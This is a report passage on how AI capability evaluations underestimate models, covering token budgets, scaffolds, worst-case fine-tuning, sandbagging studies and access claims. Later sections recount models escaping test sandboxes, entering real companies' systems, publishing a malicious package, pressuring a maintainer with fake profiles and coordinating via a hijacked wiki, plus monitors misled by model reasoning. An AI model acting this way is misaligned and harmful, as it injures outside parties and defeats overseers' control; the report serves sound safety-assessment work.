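The gains in software engineering are small partly because the comparison starts from a high token limit. For Terminal-Bench, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the usual range, 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours. The median time limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts lower and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. So a tester who already allows many tokens would gain little on these tasks by allowing more, but one who uses ordinary limits may miss a large improvement.

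On HealthBench, no model improved much when given more computing than the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where it gets weak feedback or none. Even so, testers had not yet seen the models' best performance on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. A user would still need a way to recognise the good answer.

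Newer models gained more from large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A token limit that was high enough for one generation may therefore be too low for the next. A developer who keeps the limit fixed to keep results comparable will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

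McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound. They used one simple agent program for every benchmark, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. They did not tailor it to the tasks or try more elaborate ways of searching for an answer, either of which might have raised the scores. However, they counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not identify which one. This gave higher scores on most benchmarks than counting only the first or last answer. The results are thus a lower bound on what the models can produce, but a user who cannot check the answers may get less from them.

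Readers of published test results often cannot tell whether a model ran out of tokens or steps. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on the main benchmarks, including developers' own documents and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a step limit.

### What the budget does to cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, larger token budgets made little difference until recently. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, explains that many earlier models soon lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. Frontier models from November 2025 onwards could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, at least one model succeeded only when the limit rose from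 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

AISI also expresses the difference as a time horizon. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to *More compute, more capability*. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an assessor who tested only with the smaller budget would have been about 13 months behind. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the earlier estimate of the rate was too low.

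A fixed token limit stops an agent on the longest tasks but not on short ones. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. It estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Serious attacks tend to be long, so a test with a low limit is least reliable as evidence of inability on the tasks most like them.

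More effort does not always reveal more ability. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two commercial coding agents did no better than METR's own simpler agent software. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for its tests, which is the budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. A failure at that budget is much stronger evidence that the model cannot do the task, though only with the agent software and tools that the testers used.

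### Published findings about older models

Published research often describes models that are no longer the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the tested models lag behind in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a research database for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and recorded which models each paper had tested. Then, for each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one available to the public at the time of the test. They measured strength on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

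Among the 12,668 papers Gringras and Salahshoor could place on this scale, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. In the revised version, the gap grows by 4.07 points a year. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of these papers said only "ChatGPT" and Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume which version that was.

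The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a delay of a year. The 746 papers that gave a date and had a score on the index had a median gap of only 3.52, a third of the headline number. Authors who record the date may be more careful in other ways too, so this figure may be too low for the literature as a whole, but it is the only one that does not depend on a guess about dates.

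The papers also omit settings that can change a result. Of the papers available in full that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

The study did not repeat any of the tests, so it does not show how many findings would change with a newer model. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones, which counts against the suspicion that "AI cannot do this" papers come mainly from people using old models. Developers normally test their own newest models, so the lag mostly affects outside evidence that a safety case or a regulator might cite. Such evidence may not cover the model the safety case is about.

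### Fine-tuning as a test of inability

The standard inability argument assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability a model has. OpenAI relied on this assumption in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model through further training. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

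OpenAI used its most effective methods to train versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It then compared these versions with its own o3, whose weights were not public, and with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The extra training raised the biology scores substantially. On the written questions where the released model had scored zero, the trained version beat the estimated score of human experts, partly because it now answered them. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the others. The two were about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, the extra training changed little. The trained version stayed below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network exercises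 without hints.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold and would add little to what other open models already made possible. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group agreed that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold, and OpenAI released the model.

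This is a much better test of inability than a refusal rate, because it is meant to replicate what an attacker would do. But much of the argument rests on comparing gpt-oss with o3, so any mistake in judging o3 carries over to gpt-oss. The safety margin was probably also small in biology, where OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the High threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered o3 well below the threshold.

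Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same training, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. The comparison was cautious in this respect, but they warn against looking only at the size of the step, because a series of open releases could cross a dangerous threshold even if each was only slightly better than the last.

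Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have missed some of the model's ability, including small and incomplete training data and simple agent software. They tried several other ways to improve the cybersecurity results, and none added more than four points. This fits AISI's account of models from before November 2025, but it is no reason to expect the same of newer models.

### Models that underperform on purpose

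Everything so far assumes that the model does its best in the test, but a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. If a capable model would fail on purpose, failure is just as likely with the ability as without it, so failure is not evidence of inability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument and concludes that a safety case has to assume the model cooperates if it infers inability from behaviour alone.

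*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could train the models itself. Both results are worse than guessing. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models. It also improved some of the other models, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

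This is more encouraging for an inability argument than the detection scores suggest, because testers need to see the model's full ability but don't need to know whether it was hiding any. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a precaution. But they studied only ten models, including those from a practice round, and a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist the training better than one that people trained to underperform. The training did not work when it used tasks other than the ones where the models underperformed, so testers would need at least one correct example of the task in question.

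A check from clinical psychology has worked less well. A patient who scores worse than chance on a multiple-choice test must know some of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this check to small language models told to underperform, but the models did not score below chance.

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated, and this awareness made them misbehave less. This is evidence that models can behave differently in tests than in use, but it does not show that they hide abilities of their own accord. By December 2025, however, Taylor and colleagues could cite demonstrations of many of the skills that sandbagging requires, some in artificial scenarios, though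 they thought basic monitoring would probably catch the models of the time.

### How much effort is enough

Testers can also try too hard. If only a leading AI company could get a certain result from a model, that result is weak evidence of what an amateur could do with it, and a developer who treats it as decisive may withhold a useful model without making anyone safer. Testers should therefore match their effort to what the actor in the risk model could manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes this among its criteria for rating developers' safety policies. It gave one policy 75% for tying the effort in its tests to the resources of likely attackers, and recommended describing those resources in more detail.

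The strength of this objection depends on the kind of effort. It is somewhat persuasive against worst-case fine-tuning, since few attackers have millions of dollars and OpenAI's training methods. But one capable group can fine-tune a model and publish it for everyone else, as people have already done with versions of open models that no longer refuse requests.

The objection is much weaker against large token budgets. AISI's average run cost about $10, and most of the extra effort is letting the model continue. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get them.

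Telling the model whether its answers are right is harder to justify, because many real users could not do so. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Giving the feedback is too generous unless the actor can check each result, for example by running a program.

Repeated attempts raise a similar issue. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level capture-the-flag exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced group searching published software for weaknesses in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same test result could therefore support the argument that the intruder cannot succeed, while weakening that argument for the group.

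AISI and McFadyen et al. both recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. An assessor can then look up the score at the budget the actor in the risk model could afford, and see how much a larger budget would change it. The assessor has to repeat this periodically even if the model hasn't changed, because the same money buys more tokens as prices fall.

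## How scaffolding changes what a model can do

Changing the scaffolding, like increasing the budget, can get more from a model. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around the model. By itself, a language model only reads and writes text. If it writes a command, another program has to run the command and send back the output.

The simplest scaffold is a loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. This lets the model react to what it finds instead of writing a complete answer without feedback. Most scaffolds also manage memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it keeps nothing between requests, so the software has to resend any earlier text it needs. On a long task, the scaffold can drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary, or store it in files for the model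 to search. Some scaffolds also divide the work, so that one copy of the model plans and others each do a part.

Many scaffolds check the model's work, for example by running its code or having another copy of the model review it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, the model completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a check catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step goes right 99% of the time, and the same model completes the task about 82% of the time.

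A test score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together, and an actor is free to use a different scaffold.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the scaffold matters when the model and the questions stay the same. GAIA is a set of tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. Starace took 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question with every combination of five models and three scaffolds.

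The first scaffold, ReAct, is the simple loop. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that reviews progress and can request changes. In the third, the model writes a whole plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold, easier questions | Same gap, harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
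| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

These figures leave out runs that failed because of a software fault, which affected only the Anthropic models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap on the harder questions shrinks to 14 points for Opus and 10 for Sonnet.

Some of the gaps are probably noise, because the best of three scores will be above the worst by chance even if the scaffolds are equally good. Comparing two particular scaffolds avoids this problem. On the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat the simple loop by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, all clearly more than chance would explain. The differences for Gemini (6 points) and GPT-5.5 (2 points) could be chance, but Gemini did clearly better with the plan-first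 scaffold than with the loop.

The large differences, including Opus's 28 points, may partly reflect the scaffolds' tools as well as their structure. Starace ran the simple loop unmodified, with a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had, and without their text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. The clearest result of that comparison is that a scaffold can hurt performance. Haiku, the smallest model, got only 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to write its whole plan first, clearly worse than with either of the other scaffolds.

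Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace this reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use, when reasoning is on.

Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who tests with a single scaffold. The simple loop was the default for GAIA in the testing package Starace used. An assessor who accepted the default would have recorded 56% for Opus on the harder questions, when it could score 84%. Adding a standard correction would not have fixed this, because Opus needed a correction of close to zero on the easier questions and 28 points on the harder ones.

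### One model at 70% and at 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

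The setups differ mainly in what the model remembers. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the standard setup discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and summarize older history instead of deleting it. This roughly tripled the score on the public games and cut the text the model wrote to about a sixth.

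ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the foundation's own tests of a later model with both setups. The standard setup carries forward notes that the model selects. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
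| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, OpenAI's tests) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are its best with each setup. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At low reasoning effort, the gap was much wider, 17.5% compared with 98.0%. Because the score measures efficiency, part of each gap may come from games the model finished slowly rather than games it could not finish.

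Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps such comparisons fair. The choice of setup can change the ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, but in ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one score per model, it scores 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

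For an inability argument, however, the adapted setup is the fairer test. It gives the model only the memory it has in ordinary use, with no hints about the games or additional tools. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, so the standard score understates what customers can already get from the model.

But the scaffold accounts for only part of the rise since March. On the standard setup, OpenAI's models went from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right to attribute GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the setup. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% mixes a better model with a better scaffold. The standard setup has also changed a little. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a rewritten prompt that explicitly invites the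 model to carry notes forward, at a time when the best score was 1.5%. The rewording may account for some of the later improvement, though surely not most of it.

### Two security results that did not last

Scaffolding had already overturned published findings about hacking in 2024. That April, Meta researchers published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in short programs. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to change the balance between attack and defence.

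Two months later, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google's security team Project Zero published *Project Naptime*. They thought the tests had left out the conditions human researchers work under, so they gave models of the same generation room to reason, ordinary analysis tools, automatic checking of answers, and several separate attempts. The best score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00, and on a harder group from 0.24 to 0.76, about a threefold improvement. The often-quoted twentyfold improvement comes from the first group, and is so large mainly because the original score was close to zero. Glazunov and Brand stressed that these isolated exercises are a long way from real security research.

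The second reversal needed even less engineering. InterCode-CTF is a set of hacking exercises written for high-school students. Google DeepMind's best result on it in a 2024 evaluation of dangerous capabilities was 29%, and another team later reached 72%. In December 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, published *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, which reported 95% from a simple agent with basic tools, a prompt that asked for a plan, and repeated attempts. Palisade used newer models than DeepMind had, so the scaffold does not explain all of the 66-point difference. But the finding that current models could not do most of the exercises was out of date within a year.

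Models have since improved so much that tests like these now reveal little. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a more recent security benchmark. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on it, and that on another benchmark, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. A claim that a frontier model cannot carry out some kind of attack now has to rest on harder tests such as ExploitGym, and a single score on such a test doesn't show how much a better scaffold would add.

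### Attackers and hobbyists with their own scaffolds

The gap between a tester's scaffold and an attacker's has already appeared in practice. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded against a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

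That share is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company published little that outsiders could check it against. The share also measures how much of the work was automated, not how much the AI added to what the group could have done anyway. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully automated attacks. Still, a test in which a person chats with the model would have been a poor guide to what this group could do, because most of the campaign ran without a person in the conversation.

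A state can employ engineers to build scaffolds, but a good scaffold does not require a state's resources. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to a public contest on the ARC tests. The entry ran a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with public weights, on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. Each agent tested its guesses about a game in short sequences of moves. It saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that it could still read after it lost access to the earlier conversation. The best entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

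The highest ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's table for any model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, is 5.81%. From that table alone, someone might have concluded that models anyone can download can barely play such games. Frieder's higher score came from a different model and a different set of games, and Frieder also used additional training, so the scaffold cannot explain the whole difference. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

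Faisal reports that all the contest's winning entries are open source and run offline. An actor who could not design a good scaffold may therefore be able to download one. This weakens any inability argument that relies on the actor's lack of engineering skill, at least for tasks where a published scaffold also works.

### Where scaffolds add little

Elaborate scaffolds do not always help. METR found that two commercial coding agents did no better than its own simpler software. Starace had predicted that planning first would help especially on questions with attached documents. Only one of ten comparisons clearly showed this, and the effect disappeared after Starace removed the runs with the software fault. But there were only sixteen such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly with the simple loop.

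Scaffolds may also matter less for some properties than for others. Starace cites research by Gringras which found that scaffolds had little effect on safety scores when the test format stayed the same, based on 62,808 observations across six frontier models. Ndzomga compared 33 scaffolds and found that they changed models' scores but mostly did not change the models' ranking. A stable ranking helps a customer choose a model, but an inability argument depends on whether the score itself is above or below a threshold.

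A stronger objection is that capable models may no longer need scaffolding. In December 2025, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, was Claude Opus 4.5 with 37.6%. Poetiq, a company, had reached 54% with a scaffold built on Gemini 3 Pro, according to ARC Prize, at $30 a puzzle compared with $2.20 for Opus. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, so the scaffold was ahead for about six months at most. Several models have since passed 90%.

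If new models soon do unaided what older ones could do only with a scaffold, today's best scaffolded result gives assessors an early warning about the next generation. Clymer and colleagues proposed a safety margin partly to cover improvements in scaffolding that testers had not found. A model that stays below the threshold with a plain scaffold but crosses it with a better one has already used up that margin.

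The evidence that stronger models gain less is also mixed. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank steadily from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap. One explanation is that scaffolds help most with tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and that this edge lies at harder tasks for stronger models. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this well, since its scores hardly changed between scaffolds at either difficulty level. Until someone tests the idea on more models, an assessor has no good reason to assume that the scaffold will make little difference to a frontier model's performance on dangerous tasks.

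Models have also begun to build parts of the scaffold themselves. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code. For each game it wrote programs to read the board, predict what would happen next and search for a plan, and it kept its own notes. In one maze game it started with a program to find a path, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards and to compare its predictions with what it saw. Such a model can write its own scaffold during a test if it has a plain loop and a place to run code, so that setup does not test the model without a scaffold.

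## When inability depends on what the system can reach

A scaffold can run a model's commands, but their effect depends on what they can reach. A model may fail at a harmful task because it lacks the skill or the means, such as a network connection, an account, a tool or money. A model that has the skill and lacks only the means could become able to do the task as soon as it gets them, like a locksmith who is handed tools.

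The claim that a model has no internet access describes the model's surroundings, so it can become false overnight without any change in the model, and no test of the model's skill will reveal this. Under the definitions of Clymer and colleagues, an argument that depends on such a claim is a control argument, because a closed network is a restriction. It is easy to mistake for an inability argument because "the model cannot reach the internet" sounds like a statement about the model.

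### Four tests with an open connection

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skill before release with capture-the-flag exercises. The models run without the released products' cyber safeguards so that the exercises measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that running them this way is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The evidence about the models' skill therefore came from tests that relied on the claim that the models could not reach systems outside that environment.

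In four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. While searching for the exercises' fictional targets, the models reached and entered real systems. The same outside partner, the security company Irregular, had built all four exercises.

| Model | Test runs | Who was affected |
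| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Outside parties, in January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, which had user data copied and records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | PyPI, a public software repository where the model published a malicious package; the owners of 15 systems that ran it; a security company |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | A company with no connection to the exercise |

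Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its first disclosure before publishing it, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three of the cases by the next day. The AI agent used for this search missed a set of transcripts containing the January case, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found the same four cases. Anthropic reports that the review found no others of similar or worse severity.

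The wider search is good evidence that such cases were rare. It also found the four known cases again, which is a positive control of the kind Kaur recommends, but a small one. By the upper-bound formula, a search that catches four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such cases. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

The false statement about internet access may have made the models' behaviour worse. In July Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was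 real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic still thinks the set-up contributed. A model told it is offline can easily explain away anything that looks real. The error left a route open and also gave the models less reason to be careful about using it.

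### When a model can get the means for itself

The OpenAI case that prompted Anthropic's search was different, because the test environment was meant to be sealed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped it by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). The claim that the models could not reach the internet had depended on the claim that they lacked the skill to escape.

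OpenAI acknowledges that the breach was serious but calls a lawsuit over it "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it.

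The Hugging Face breach shows why an assessor can't simply multiply the chance that a model has a skill by the chance that it has the means. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model could carry out a serious attack, and a 2% chance that somebody has left its environment open. Multiplying these gives 0.6%. But the calculation needs the chance of access for a model that has the skill:

P(skill and means) = P(skill) × P(means, given skill)

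If a model skilled enough for the attack would also escape its isolation one time in five, the probability is 6%, ten times as high, and isolation protects least against the models most capable of the attack.

Models can also acquire smaller resources during a task. Mythos 5 needed an account on a public service, which required an email address. It first tried to get an address that required a phone number, and looked for money to pay for the number, but failed. It then found a way to register without a phone number. Opening an account is almost exactly the task that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a proxy for an AI system supporting itself online. A tester who stopped the run when the model failed to get a phone number would have recorded that it could not register, although it later did.

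The UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the assumption that failed was that a connected agent would keep to the exercise, not that the agent lacked access.

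Meta and Google have confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### Eleven months without the filters

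What a person can do with AI depends partly on which version of a model they can reach. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that check conversations and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. Classifiers are a safeguard, so an inability argument can't rely on them. But the claim that nobody outside the company can use the model without them is an access claim, and it can fail in the same way as a claim about internet access.

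In August, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that this claim had been false for eleven months. The first models with these classifiers came out in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not check any conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to the report's figures as given in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off logging as well as blocking (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*), which probably helped the gap go unnoticed.

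Anthropic says it found no concerning misuse, although the gap led it to revise an earlier risk rating, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The finding is reassuring about what these contractors did, but it is much weaker evidence about what any of them could have done. Among 50,000 people, one with bad intentions would have been enough to matter.

Evidence about how well the classifiers worked could not have exposed the problem, because knowing how often a filter catches dangerous requests does not show whether all the traffic passes through it. Any safety claim from those eleven months that assumed complete coverage was wrong.

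### A language model in control of a robot

Somebody had meant to withhold the means discussed so far, but developers and users also add tools on purpose. A new tool can give a model abilities that no earlier test covered. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models had to perform ten household and light industrial tasks, such as carrying a box to a shelf.

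Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

The results varied greatly between tasks. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. An assessor who knew only how these models performed on text and code would have had trouble predicting either the successes or the failures.

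This was a simulation of harmless tasks, so it does not show whether a model could do damage with a real robot, but it does show how quickly what a model "cannot" do can change when someone connects it to something new. In its own robotics research, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team concluded that the frontier models of the time "cannot control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy", meaning software that has already learned to move the robot. That conclusion no longer applies once someone gives the model such software. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

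A developer may itself add such tools after writing the safety case. For example, Anthropic is previewing a shared specification for AI agents to operate physical devices. Its first users are research laboratories and manufacturers.

### Evidence for claims about access

A safety case should state claims about access separately from claims about skill, and support each access claim with its own evidence. For "the model has no internet access", this means recording which connections the environment allows, who checked them and when, and what kinds of change would require another check. A low score on a hacking test or a line in the model's instructions cannot replace this evidence.

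Checking an environment for a known kind of opening is much easier than testing a system for a skill. Before a run starts, someone can try to connect to the internet from inside the environment. If they succeed, the claim that the system cannot reach the internet is false, and no questions about elicitation arise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and admits that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

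Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor replacement for this check. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. In its first search of 141,006 runs, it found six with unauthorised access. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six.

Continuous checks matter because an environment can change after the first check and a model may do something unexpected during a run. The Anthropic runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to intervene if an alarm had gone off. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access in real time, ends the task and alerts someone.

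The monitor's inputs also matter. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. A model's reasoning can't distort a record of network traffic in this way. Anthropic now recommends that partners monitor the model's reasoning, its actions and the network together.

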